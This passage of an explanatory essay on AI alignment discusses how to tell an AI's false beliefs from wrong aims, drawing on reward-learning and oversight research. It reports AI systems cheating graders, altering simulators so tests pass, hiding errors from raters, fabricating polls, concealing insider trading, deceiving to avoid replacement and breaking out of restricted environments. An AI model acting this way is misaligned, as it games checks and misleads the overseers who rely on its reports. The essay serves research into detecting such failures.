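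The division is meant to match failures with remedies. Developers can reduce mistakes by making systems more capable and better informed, keeping them out of extremely high-stakes situations, checking their actions before they are carried out, and deploying them in stages. Google DeepMind's researchers think mistakes are much less likely than misalignment to cause severe harm, with possible exceptions in military use and in research that produces dangerous technologies. This partly answers the objection to Christiano's definition. A mistake can do as much harm as a bad goal, but a merely mistaken system does not look for ways around the safeguards.

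The two ways of dividing failures give different results when training produces the false belief. In one of the paper's scenarios, training rewards a stock-trading AI for making money and penalises it when somebody catches it using inside information. Such training may select for a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraudulent step. On Christiano's definition this system could be aligned, since it may be trying to do what its operators want but be wrong about what they allow. On Google DeepMind's definition it is misaligned, because the false belief comes from its training. The second classification is more useful to someone who has to repair the system, because telling it the truth would achieve little if training kept rewarding it for forgetting.

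Even the assistant that buys apples could fail for either an extrinsic or an intrinsic reason, with the same belief and the same purchase in both cases. The reason is extrinsic if H's tastes changed this morning and nobody told the assistant, and intrinsic if raters gave higher marks for apples throughout training.

Real failures can have both extrinsic and intrinsic reasons. Before the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the models had been falsely told that they had no internet access, which is an extrinsic reason. Anthropic also blamed biased reasoning about whether the environment was real, which is an intrinsic one. If that bias favoured whichever conclusion let the models finish the exercise, their aim partly caused their false belief, and correcting the belief alone would not have fully fixed the problem.

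### Telling the system the truth

The natural way to tell the two errors apart is to give the system the fact it seems to be missing and see whether it changes what it does. The table applies this test to three assistants that all began by buying apples. In the last column, H wants organic oranges but could not tell them from ordinary ones, which are easier to get.

| What the assistant wants | Before any correction | H explains the preference for oranges and will look in the bag | H wants organic oranges but could not tell the difference |
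|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever H wants | Buys apples | Buys oranges | Buys organic oranges |
| H's approval | Buys apples | Buys oranges | Buys ordinary oranges |
| Apples | Buys apples | Buys apples, unless this would cost it the job | Buys apples, with the same exception |

Correction exposes the assistant that wants apples, unless it sees a reason to hide that aim, but it doesn't expose the assistant that wants approval. The assistant that wants approval had made an error of belief, because it was wrong about what would please H, and H's explanation corrected it. Passing the test therefore shows that a system had a false belief and can respond to the truth, but not that it has the right aim.

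The organic oranges are a separating case because the assistant can get H's approval without doing what H wishes. To use such a case, the testers need to know something that H could not check, which they could arrange by secretly marking the organic fruit. The assistant must also believe that nobody will check, because an approval-seeker that suspects a test will buy organic oranges too.

Failing the test is not conclusive either. An assistant that keeps buying apples may want apples, but it may also think that H was joking, know that the shop has run out of oranges, or think that it knows better. In another scenario from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, an AI helps to plan a city and decides every neighbourhood should have the same layout. It fabricates polls and hides complaints because it believes people would agree with it "if they knew better". Telling it that people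 dislike the plan would change nothing, because it already knows that.

Whether the city planner's error is one of attitude depends on what "wants" means. Christiano explained in the comments that by what H wants he means some idealisation that is hard to define, not just H's current opinion. A paternalistic system could argue that it was serving that idealisation. If the people involved would still reject the plan after learning everything relevant, the system has a false belief about them. If it would push the plan through even after learning that they would reject it, its attitude is wrong as well. The second correction is therefore more informative than the first, but someone must first establish what people would think if they knew more.

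Google DeepMind's researchers suggest that an overseer ask an AI to describe the main side effects of its plan before it acts. The AI then either answers honestly or decides to conceal them. If the overseer knew everything the AI knew and was always right to endorse the result, that would rule out misalignment. Accidents could still happen, because the AI cannot report side effects it does not foresee.

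### Asking a model what the user wanted

Researchers can also question a model afterwards. In June 2025 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported asking models that had exploited a scorer whether the user wanted them to do so. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) attributes the cheating to misalignment, on the grounds that the systems were "aware that this cheating behavior is not in line with user intentions" and cheated anyway. METR also detected and catalogued cheating by monitoring the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out before answering.

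The simplest error of belief is that the model lacked the concept or could not understand the request. If the model recognises, when asked afterwards, that its exploit was not what the user wanted, that is evidence against this explanation. But the model may not have had the user's wishes in mind at the time. The question may have prompted it to consider them for the first time, and a language model can judge a transcript of its own behaviour much as it would judge someone else's. Reasoning written before the exploit is better evidence of what the model had in mind, when it mentions what the user wants.

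The wording of the question may also influence the answer. "Was this what the user wanted?" can sound like an accusation, which could lead a model that seeks approval to confess. One control would be to ask the same question of models that solved the task honestly. If they often said no as well, a "no" from a model that cheated would mean little.

METR's finding supports the claim that the model did not act on what it knew about the user, but it does not show what the model was pursuing instead. A model pursuing the grader's acceptance could sincerely admit that the user wanted something else, and so could one pursuing the reward number or one with a strong habit of exploiting tests.

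METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) extends the same approach to a chart of incidents. One axis rates how deceptive an agent was, and the other how far it "knowingly" went beyond the scope the user intended. The chart is meant to distinguish an agent that breaks out of a restricted environment by accident from one that does so deliberately, even if both do the same damage. The ratings are reliable only if there is good evidence of what each agent knew.

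*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* describes tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models in four scenarios, in which the amount of cheating-like behaviour was highly sensitive to variations in the prompt. A model that behaves differently after a correction may therefore be responding to the change in wording rather than to the information in the correction. Researchers could test this by comparing the correction's effect with that of a sentence of similar length that contains no information about what the user wants.

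GPT-5's cheating fell steeply under the strictest prompt in *ImpossibleBench*, but that prompt contained orders as well as information. The fall looks like a passed correction test, though GPT-5 may have learned what would count against it rather than what the user wanted.

In *ConflictBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure good intentions separately from good results. They tested models in 150 interactive scenarios in which human interests conflict with a model's task or its continued existence. In one, a model that runs an industrial plant can prevent an explosion only by permanently destroying its own system. They recorded how often things turned out well for the people involved. A model may mean to help but fail through poor judgement, so they also had a judge based on GPT-5 read the model's reasoning and decide whether the model had consistently put people first.

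In text-only scenarios about scarce resources, the small model GPT-4o-mini reached a good outcome 23% of the time, but the judge considered it aligned 40% of the time. So in at least 17% of episodes, it meant well by the judge's standard but still failed. But in scenarios with video and text that tempted a model to deceive people to avoid being replaced, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a good outcome about 12% of the time, and the judge considered it aligned about as often. Poor judgement can therefore explain few of its failures.

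These figures show that the distinction can matter in practice, but they depend on the judge. A model that seeks approval could write reasoning that puts people first, and the judge would have to detect that it was insincere. Zhao and colleagues also tested GPT-5, so its scores came from a judge built on the same model.

### One action with two explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a poker game in which one action fits two opposite explanations. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds a pair of tens. He probably doesn't, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice has to call or fold, and she calls.

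Perhaps Alice wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and has concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose. Her desires and her beliefs about who will win are opposite in the two explanations. If Bob then wins with two tens, Alice made an error of belief in the first case and got what she hoped for in the second.

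Showing Bob's cards to Alice before she decides would be a correction test. If she saw two tens, she would fold if she wanted money but still call if she wanted Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that in practice people would use such a test to tell the two motives apart, but they point out that anyone who does so is already assuming a great deal about how Alice turns her wants and beliefs into actions.

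To make those assumptions explicit, they divide an agent into two parts. A *reward function* R gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1, representing what the agent wants. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in each situation:

p(R) = π.

The planner p contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and false beliefs. An observer who has watched the agent for long enough may know its policy π completely, but has to infer both p and the reward function R from π.

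Suppose an assistant buys apples until H mentions oranges, then buys oranges. We can define a reward function R that gives 1 to whatever the assistant does and 0 to anything else.

| Situation | What the assistant does | R for apples, oranges | −R for apples, oranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| H has not mentioned oranges | Buys apples | 1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| H has asked for oranges | Buys oranges | 0, 1 | 0, −1 |

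Three explanations fit this behaviour perfectly:

- A rational planner with reward R always picks the action with the highest score.
- An anti-rational planner with reward −R always picks the action with the lowest score.
- A fixed planner with no reward buys apples in the first situation and oranges in the second, whatever R is.

The correction is already in the table's second row. More tests would add rows, but all three explanations would fit those too. Watching an agent in more environments resolves some other ambiguities about its goals, but it cannot show which of these three explanations is right.

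This particular R is odd, because it rewards the assistant for being exactly as it is. The reversal works just as well on a sensible explanation, however. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R).

Suppose the sensible explanation of the assistant's behavior is that it wants to please H and plans well. Nothing it does could distinguish this from the reversed explanation, that it wants to annoy H and plans so badly that it pleases H every time.

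Armstrong and Mindermann also show that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. Someone who tries to serve an agent by guessing its reward function could therefore go badly wrong. Whatever they do, their loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation does not win

Most people would dismiss the anti-rational planner as far-fetched and expect Occam's razor to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann test this expectation by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

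Any program that produces a planner and a reward function can be made to produce the policy by adding a short instruction that applies the planner to the reward function. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three explanations in the list needs only the policy and another short instruction, such as "give 1 for doing what the policy does, then pick the highest score", so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

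A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has to specify which actions were errors and how large the errors were. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, a bias called anchoring, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to quantify how much of what people pay for each is a mistake, but the policy includes only what they pay.

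Suppose the shortest program for the policy has a million bits, each of the three odd explanations adds 100, and the sensible one adds 10,000. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, the sensible explanation starts out 2^9,900 times less probable than each of the odd ones. Its reversed version, in which the agent wants the opposite and plans backwards, is only slightly longer, so we can't use simplicity to choose between those two either.

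The argument has a gap because program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which a single character stands for the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which the short instructions really are short. Under this assumption, they prove that the odd explanations are among the simplest. They only conjecture that the sensible ones are more complex, citing the variety of human judgements about what is rational and the long failure to find a simple theory of rationality. They also consider counting a program's running time, or requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, and conclude that neither would help.

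Still, people agree fairly often about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions* about what counts as roughly rational and which wants are likely, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. For the apple-buyer, two would be enough: that it usually believes what H tells it, and that it usually picks the action it expects to serve its aim. These rule out the anti-rational explanation, so the correction test works as well as it seemed to. The approval-seeker still passes because it satisfies both assumptions.

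We could also look at how the agent reaches its decisions. The Alice who wants money estimates her chances from the cards, while the Alice who wants Bob estimates them from his behaviour. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code might reveal which she was doing, provided its variables stood for what their names suggested. Researchers are trying to read beliefs from the internals of neural networks in a similar way, but the variables there have no names.

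### What a competent agent reveals

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate what an observer could predict about an agent under strong assumptions about the planner. They assume that the agent behaves as if it had a model of the world and chose whatever would bring the most utility according to that model. They also assume that the model is *grounded*, meaning that it is right about the effects of the agent's actions in the training environment. At first they suppose that the observer knows the agent's utility, which excludes errors of attitude. The observer is then uncertain only about what the agent believes about situations it has not met.

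Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients had a certain blood pressure. Among those patients, A always worked and B worked half the time. Doctors now want to use the AI for people who take a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. We might expect the AI to choose A.

But nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients would respond at that level. In the worst case for A, it would help none of them and B would help them all. A would then help 40% of all patients and B would help 80% (20% plus 60%). The difference is −0.4, so the observer can't rule out that the AI prefers B. Bellot and colleagues construct two complete models of the world that fit every training observation: one in which A helps 80% of patients and B helps 20%, and another in which A helps 40% and B helps 80%.

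The uncertainty shrinks when the new situation was already common in training. Suppose that 95% of patients already had that blood pressure, and that the treatments worked on them as before. In the worst case for A, it would help only those 95%, while B would help half of them and all of the remaining 5%, or 52.5% of all patients. A would still be ahead by 42.5 percentage points, so the observer can be sure that the AI will not choose B, even without knowing anything else about its model of the world.

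Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can exclude an action in this way, and show that evidence from several training environments can narrow the possibilities. They also prove that the observer cannot exclude any action if the AI learns only that something has changed, and not how. Even in the training environment, the observer cannot infer some of the AI's beliefs from its behavior. For example, any behavior is compatible with the AI believing that its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have fared equally well as a member of another group.

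Finally, they drop the assumption that the observer knows what the agent wants. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own notion of health, a proxy for the one the doctors measure. If nothing connects the two, we can't use its behaviour in training to predict what it will do in a new situation. Suppose instead that when the doctors' measure indicates health, the AI's notion agrees at least 90% of the time. The worst case for A then falls from −0.4 to −0.64.

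That assumption alone can never exclude a treatment, however high the percentage, because an AI that counted every patient as healthy would satisfy it and have no preference between treatments. The observer also needs to know how the AI regards patients who are not healthy by the doctors' measure. Similarly, with rewards, it is not enough to know that a system values the intended outcome, because a rival object may satisfy the system equally well when that outcome is absent.

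### Whether language models have beliefs and attitudes

The words "belief" and "attitude" may not apply to language models. Christiano himself warns that it is unclear how to apply "trying" to an AI. He thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's motive with the objective it was optimised for and, like Turner, cites human evolution as a counterexample.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein examine two philosophical traditions. *Interpretationists* hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain sufficiently complex behaviour. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other. On his account, a desire is a tendency to act in ways that would bring about the desired state if one's beliefs were true. A belief is a tendency to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. He applied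 these definitions to agents that are at least potentially rational. Armstrong and Mindermann found that observers must bring this kind of assumption with them. *Representationalists* also require internal states that represent the world and play the right part in producing behaviour.

Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models have internal representations of the world, but they consider it an open question whether the models have stable enough dispositions to act. In favour, they cite coding agents that divide a task into steps, write and test programs, and revise their plans when something fails. Against this, the user's prompt sets such an agent's goals, each session starts afresh, and training may produce only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. They consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs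 and desires.

One possible reply is that every conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. An agent that plays chess today and one that wrote poetry yesterday might then share only their weights. A correction test within one conversation might still work, but comparing two conversations with different prompts would be like comparing two people. The other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the changing behaviour, and that the model does not always express what it believes. If so, its failures would often be errors of attitude, even when they looked like confusion.

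A model might also resemble the fixed planner with no reward. It would have a large collection of habits, and its failures would be neither false beliefs nor wrong aims, although developers could still correct them with further training. Most models probably fall somewhere in between, and where they fall may vary by task. If an exploit disappears when a model learns a particular fact, across many wordings and even when the model expects no check, developers can predict what the model will do next by treating the exploit as an error of belief. If the model's behaviour changes with every rewording, calling the exploit an error of belief or of attitude won't help them predict much, and they will learn more by finding which prompts trigger it.

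## What if the designers are the ones who are mistaken?

The assistant that bought apples was wrong about what its user wanted. The people who write a reward can also be wrong about the world, the system, or what they saw the system do. A system with no false beliefs can then maximise the reward and still fail to produce the outcome they intended.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, give a minimal example in which a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot cannot act again after pressing either. The supervisor wants the safe state but has confused the switches. Suppose they think the left switch is safe, when in fact the right one is.

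| Reward | What the supervisor expects | What a robot that knows the wiring does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for pressing left, 0 for right | The robot ends up safe | Presses left and ends up unsafe |
| 0 for pressing left, 1 for right | The robot ends up unsafe | Presses right and ends up safe |
| 1 for ending up safe, by either switch | The robot ends up safe | Presses right and ends up safe |

The supervisor would choose the first reward and reject the second. Mechergui and Sreedharan use the example to prove that sometimes no reward both satisfies the supervisor and produces the outcome the supervisor wants. The proof works only because the third reward is unavailable. In their set-up, each reward is for an action taken in a state, and the robot takes no action in the end states, so the supervisor can reward only the presses. A designer who can reward the outcome itself does not need to know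 which switch produces it.

Their definition of misspecification therefore uses the supervisor's expectations instead of a "true" reward. Each expectation limits how often the robot should visit certain states (for the unsafe state, never). A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy the supervisor thinks it might produce would meet those expectations in the world as the supervisor pictures it. A human-sufficient reward is *misspecified* if, in the robot's actual environment, at least one optimal policy violates at least one expectation.

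A supervisor can understand the world and still be mistaken about what will earn the reward. The designers of the block-stacking task knew how blocks behave, but didn't foresee that flipping one would earn the reward. On this account, the robot should aim to meet the designers' expectations rather than maximise the reward, and should recognise when it can't meet them. It has to infer these expectations because people rarely state them all. They may not bother to rule out things they think impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table.

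### Rewarding the means

Rewarding only the outcome is often impractical, so designers also reward steps towards it, as they did for the stacking arm. These rewards reflect the designers' belief about how to reach the goal, and they can do harm even when that belief is true.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses an example with only three states to show how much harm a designer's mistake can do. At each step the agent chooses to move or stay, but it cannot stay at the goal.

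| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Effect of moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | Reaches the means with a small probability ε |
| Means | −1 | M/20 | Reaches the goal |
| Goal | M | M | Returns to the common state |

The best policy always moves, and its average true reward per step is

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε).

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the policy's true average reward is 0.97. The same policy averages 1.03 under the proxy, but an agent that reaches the means and stays there collects 5 at every step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there, and its true average is −1, the worst possible.

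The proxy gives the wrong reward for one of the three states, and the error is only a twentieth of the goal's reward. Whether this error matters depends on ε, not M. Staying yields more reward when M/20 is greater than εM/(1 + ε), which is true when ε is below 1/19. If the agent could return to the goal more often, with ε above 1/19, the same proxy would produce the right behaviour. The danger arises when the goal is hard to revisit and a step on the way to it is easy to repeat. The arm that kept holding its brick to collect more of the grasping reward was stuck in a similar way.

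Learning the reward from people's choices does not avoid the problem, because people judge an action partly by where it leads. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and want to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell these reasons apart will cook more vegetables even when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

The usual method assumes that people compare two clips of behaviour by adding up the rewards within each. Suppose they also count V, the future reward they expect after a clip ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips are single steps and there is enough data, the learned reward equals V plus a constant. An agent then gets high reward just for being in a promising position. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key, agents trained on a learned reward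 stopped at the top rung and stayed there.

They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI rewarded for each short success might never move on, since a cured patient would stop coming and provide no more reward. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), describe a method that estimates reward and anticipated reward separately from the same choices. But even a small remaining confusion between the two could cause trouble in the three-state example.

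People's expectations also depend on how capable they think the system is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who assumes the car drives perfectly prefers the clip of the cliff road, and training on that preference could send a car that drives poorly over the edge.

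One experiment used simulated raters and a small grid with cliffs to test whether raters get better results when they know how often an agent makes errors. When the agent acted at random half the time, raters who knew this produced an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for raters who assumed it made no errors. At a 10% error rate, however, the raters who assumed no errors did better, averaging 3.1 against 1.5 for those who knew the rate.

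Dandekar and colleagues also showed people a video of a simulated car driving either well or badly before asking them to compare other clips. There were 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the car crash chose the cautious clips more often (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video.

### Rewarding only outcomes

These results seem to favour rewarding the outcome and leaving the means to the system. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that doing so becomes dangerous once the system is capable enough, because designers cannot fully describe good outcomes either.

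In the paper's model, a true reward r* gives every outcome a score between −1 and 1. The designers supply a proxy r̂ in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two others. One knows nothing and is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The other knows its environment perfectly but maximises a reward unrelated to what the designers want. It may do far worse than the first because it is competent enough to rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose.

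Call the second agent's average true reward V̄ and its standard deviation σ. Marklund and colleagues count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† that lies between V̄ + σ/2 and the ignorant agent's score. They prove that a proxy can keep the agent at or above the threshold only if the proxy contains enough information about the true reward:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ/2).

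The left side is the information in bits. p is the highest average chance of success that any outcome has when a capable agent tries to bring it about. D measures how easy it is to tell apart two biased coins that land heads with the two given probabilities. The factor 1/p appears because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be achievable, so they have to identify many acceptable ones to make it likely that at least one is.

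The theorem does not prove by itself that a safe proxy is out of reach, because that depends on how small p and V̄ are. With invented values of 0.5 for V† and 0.01 for V̄ + σ/2, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is far less than developers already use to train a reward model.

Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would be enormous for a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. For illustration, they suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designers might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. In their example, the agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that its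 code still passes the tests. The designers could forbid either trick if they thought of it, but they would also have to think of every other trick.

The proof also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible tells us nothing about the others. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within clusters of similar outcomes, but none between clusters. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that human values are more orderly than this. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten things nearly everyone values, such as health. He expects that an AI could infer people's dislike of unprecedented catastrophes in the same way. If he is right, a few basic values could rule out vast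 numbers of outcomes at once, and the bound would not apply in its present form.

The model also does not cover designers who keep correcting the proxy while the agent works, or trained systems that no longer optimise any explicit objective. Within the model, less capable agents are safer. A third theorem shows that even a proxy with very little information can improve on the ignorant agent's score if the optimisation is gentle enough and some of the best uninformed policies are in fact better than others.

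### Raters who see only part of what happened

Someone also has to judge whether the outcome occurred. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what a system did. In its main example, the rater sees only a log of an agent's work on a software installation. The agent can skip the installation, attempt it openly, or attempt it with a command that hides any error message. If an attempt succeeds, the log shows the success whether or not the command hides errors.

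In an invented example, half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 10 to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user discovers it later. Doing nothing is worth 0.

- An open attempt is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5 on average.
- A hidden attempt is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2.
- When the log is empty, a rater who sees a 10% chance of a hidden failure, and otherwise assumes that the agent did nothing, values the result at −0.6. To this rater, hidden attempts look worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 4.7.

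Training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide errors. Open attempts would look better only if the rater suspected a hidden failure more than five times in six.

Raters who are too suspicious cause a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so the rater suspects that the agent skipped it. The agent learns to produce long logs that the user does not want. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, and compare it to a student who spends a whole meeting with an adviser proving that last week's work got done. They call the first problem *deceptive inflation*. It occurs when a policy looks better to raters because it makes them overestimate it more, whether or not it intends to deceive them.

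They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever training on such ratings leads away from the best policy, provided that the same events always produce the same log. The reason is simple arithmetic. Write J for a policy's true average return, E⁺ for the average amount by which raters overestimate it and E⁻ for the average amount by which they underestimate it. The return as it appears to raters is

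J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

If the trained policy looks better than the best policy but is really worse, it must have a larger E⁺ or a smaller E⁻.

Designers can do better if they know what raters see and how they interpret it. In four small tests with a simulated rater, taking this into account produced the best policy in three cases where ordinary training had not, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. Successful open and hidden installations leave identical logs, so designers can infer only an average of their values from the ratings. A reward can therefore fit the ratings as well as the correct one does while greatly overvaluing hidden successes, if it undervalues open ones to compensate.

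*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces beliefs about whole sequences of events with beliefs about a few features that matter to the rater. For example, if designers know that a rater thought the simulated hand had grasped the ball, they can attribute the good rating to grasping rather than hovering.

In practice, nobody has a list of the features that a rater uses. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal features of a large AI model could be used in their place, if a linear map connects the two. Their paper is theoretical and does not test this. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers the reverse problem, in which the system cannot observe facts such as the user's beliefs and feelings. Estimating them can help, but how much depends on how accurate the estimates are.

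### Values that refer to a picture of the world

Translating between human and machine concepts requires each human concept to have a machine counterpart, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth doubts that it always will. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) explains that people mostly care about things they infer rather than observe, such as the happiness they infer from a smile. He models a person as choosing actions to maximise E[u(X)], where u represents what they value, X includes hidden quantities such as other people's happiness, and E is the expectation based on the person's own picture of the world.

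People want the things they care about to go well, not just to believe that they are going well. For example, someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, even though they will never find out. A system that learns only from people's estimates of how things are going can badly misjudge what they want. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. People give low ranks to worlds with pictures of mass graves, which usually come from news reports, but they do not notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI concludes that people want atrocities kept out of the news.

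What a person wants makes sense only within their picture of the world, which may be wrong. In Wentworth's example, someone wants ghosts to be happy, and doesn't just want to believe that they are. An AI can't help the ghosts because they don't exist.

A subtler case comes from Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021). People talk about depression as a hidden cause of various symptoms, whereas many psychologists, according to Demski, regard it as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. A simplified version of the two pictures might look like this:

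Person's picture: poor sleep ← depression → low mood

System's picture: poor sleep → tiredness → low mood → poor sleep

Suppose the person asks the system to cure a friend's depression, and the system considers a sleeping pill. The person thinks the pill would treat a symptom but not its cause. In the system's model, better sleep reduces tiredness and improves mood, which helps the friend keep sleeping well, so the pill might end the cycle. But that model has no variable for depression. "Depression" could correspond to low mood, to the combination of poor sleep, tiredness and low mood, or to the tendency of the cycle to continue, and each reading could favour a different treatment.

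If the system adopts the person's understanding of depression, it will predict badly and may reject a pill that would work. If it keeps its own understanding, it does not know what it has been asked to change. If it aims to make the person believe that the depression has gone, it pursues that belief instead of actual recovery.

Demski separates this mismatch from several related problems: people cannot fully evaluate complicated options, their behaviour fits many different sets of values, and a system might change their values to make them easier to satisfy. To address the mismatch itself, he suggests starting from what the person would accept as a better way of tracking the truth. Someone who does not understand depression in detail can still have good reason to trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement of it over their own. Demski proposes that an AI should likewise pursue people's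 values using models that, by people's own standards, track what they care about well. The AI's estimate should agree with the truth rather than with the person's estimate, since the AI could get the person to agree with it by fooling them.

In a review of Wentworth's essay, Vanessa Kosoy objects that people learn, so their picture of the world is not fixed and is better thought of as a rough outline that many detailed theories could fill in. If each theory comes with a rule for mapping its states back onto the outline, values defined on the outline apply to every theory. This would cover the case of depression if such a rule exists, but it would not help someone whose outline has to contain ghosts.

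A more practical objection is that the system may already have the right concept, so designers only need to point to it. Wentworth accepts that some concepts match real patterns. Even an alien with a very different picture of the world could notice that it can learn about other trees by examining one. A commenter on Demski's essay argues that "people have values and feelings" is a similarly natural idea, which a learner would form just by predicting the world. Designers would then need to train a system to care about people as it understands them, without first writing a definition. This seems more plausible for language models, which learn from human writing, than for the abstract agents Wentworth and Demski had in mind.

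If a system shares the designers' concept, they don't need to translate it, but they still have to make it the system's target. Demski replies that feedback on the system's outputs fits both the intended target and the unintended one, as in the example of the strawberry and the button. A shared concept also doesn't help if it is mistaken.

### When the request rests on a mistake

A system that has better information than the person it serves could follow the person's words, pursue the aim behind them, or do what the person would want if they knew the facts. These three options often lead to different actions.

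| Request and mistaken belief | Follow the words | Pursue the aim | Do what the person would want if informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the left switch, which the supervisor thinks is safe | Press left | Press right | Press right |
| Arrange a flu vaccination, which Miriam does not know is ineffective this year | Arrange it | Find other protection against flu | Find other protection against flu |
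| Buy cigarettes, which the smoker thinks are harmless | Buy them | Buy them, if the aim is enjoyment | Don't buy them, if the smoker would rather quit |
| Buy incense to please the ghosts of ancestors | Buy it | Impossible, as there are no ghosts | Unclear |

Miriam and the smoker come from de Font-Reaulx, although his Miriam has a vaccine that works. She values the vaccination only for how much it lowers her risk of flu. If catching flu is worth −10 to her and she believes the vaccine cuts the risk from 30% to 10%, the vaccination is worth 2 to her. If it does not change the risk, it is worth nothing. A system that knows why she wants the vaccine can therefore set aside her request for one that doesn't work and still try to protect her from flu. Mechergui and Sreedharan's robot would do much the same with the switches.

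That works when the mistake concerns only the means. The smoker's mistake is different because learning the truth might change what the smoker wants overall. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help such a person smoke. Acting on what people would want if informed gives a system much more discretion than pursuing their present aims does, and the city-planning AI that fabricated polls treated its actions as serving those informed wishes.

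Sometimes there is no settled answer about what an informed person would want. Demski imagines someone who explains honesty, diligence and family loyalty as ways of pleasing ancestral ghosts. If they learned that the ghosts don't exist, they might keep all those values, abandon everything they had based on the ghosts, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway. They might not trust their own first reaction, and an AI that predicted that reaction and acted on it would serve them badly.

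When there is time, the system can tell the person what it knows and let them decide. Van Roy suggests that the genie who granted King Midas his golden touch should have asked, "are you really sure? even food?" A supervisor who learns which switch is which will ask for the right one, and then all three policies lead to the same action. Telling them also protects against the robot itself having confused the switches.

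But the choice of what to tell people can steer them. Dandekar and colleagues changed raters' preferences with a single video, and they warn that a developer could use the same method to hide a system's failures. They recommend showing raters a representative sample of what the system currently does.

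## How can a wrong target be found in a trained system?

Training can leave a system with a target that nobody chose, even if the reward was correct. To identify that target, testers can list the possible targets that would have earned the same reward, build test cases that distinguish each one from the others, and observe what the system does.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them. To see how testers might investigate such a network, suppose most sick patients came from hospital A, which used a portable scanner, and most healthy ones came from hospital B, which used a fixed one. Each hospital also printed its name in the corner of its images.

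| X-ray | Network that detects pneumonia | Network that reads the hospital's name | Network that recognises the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
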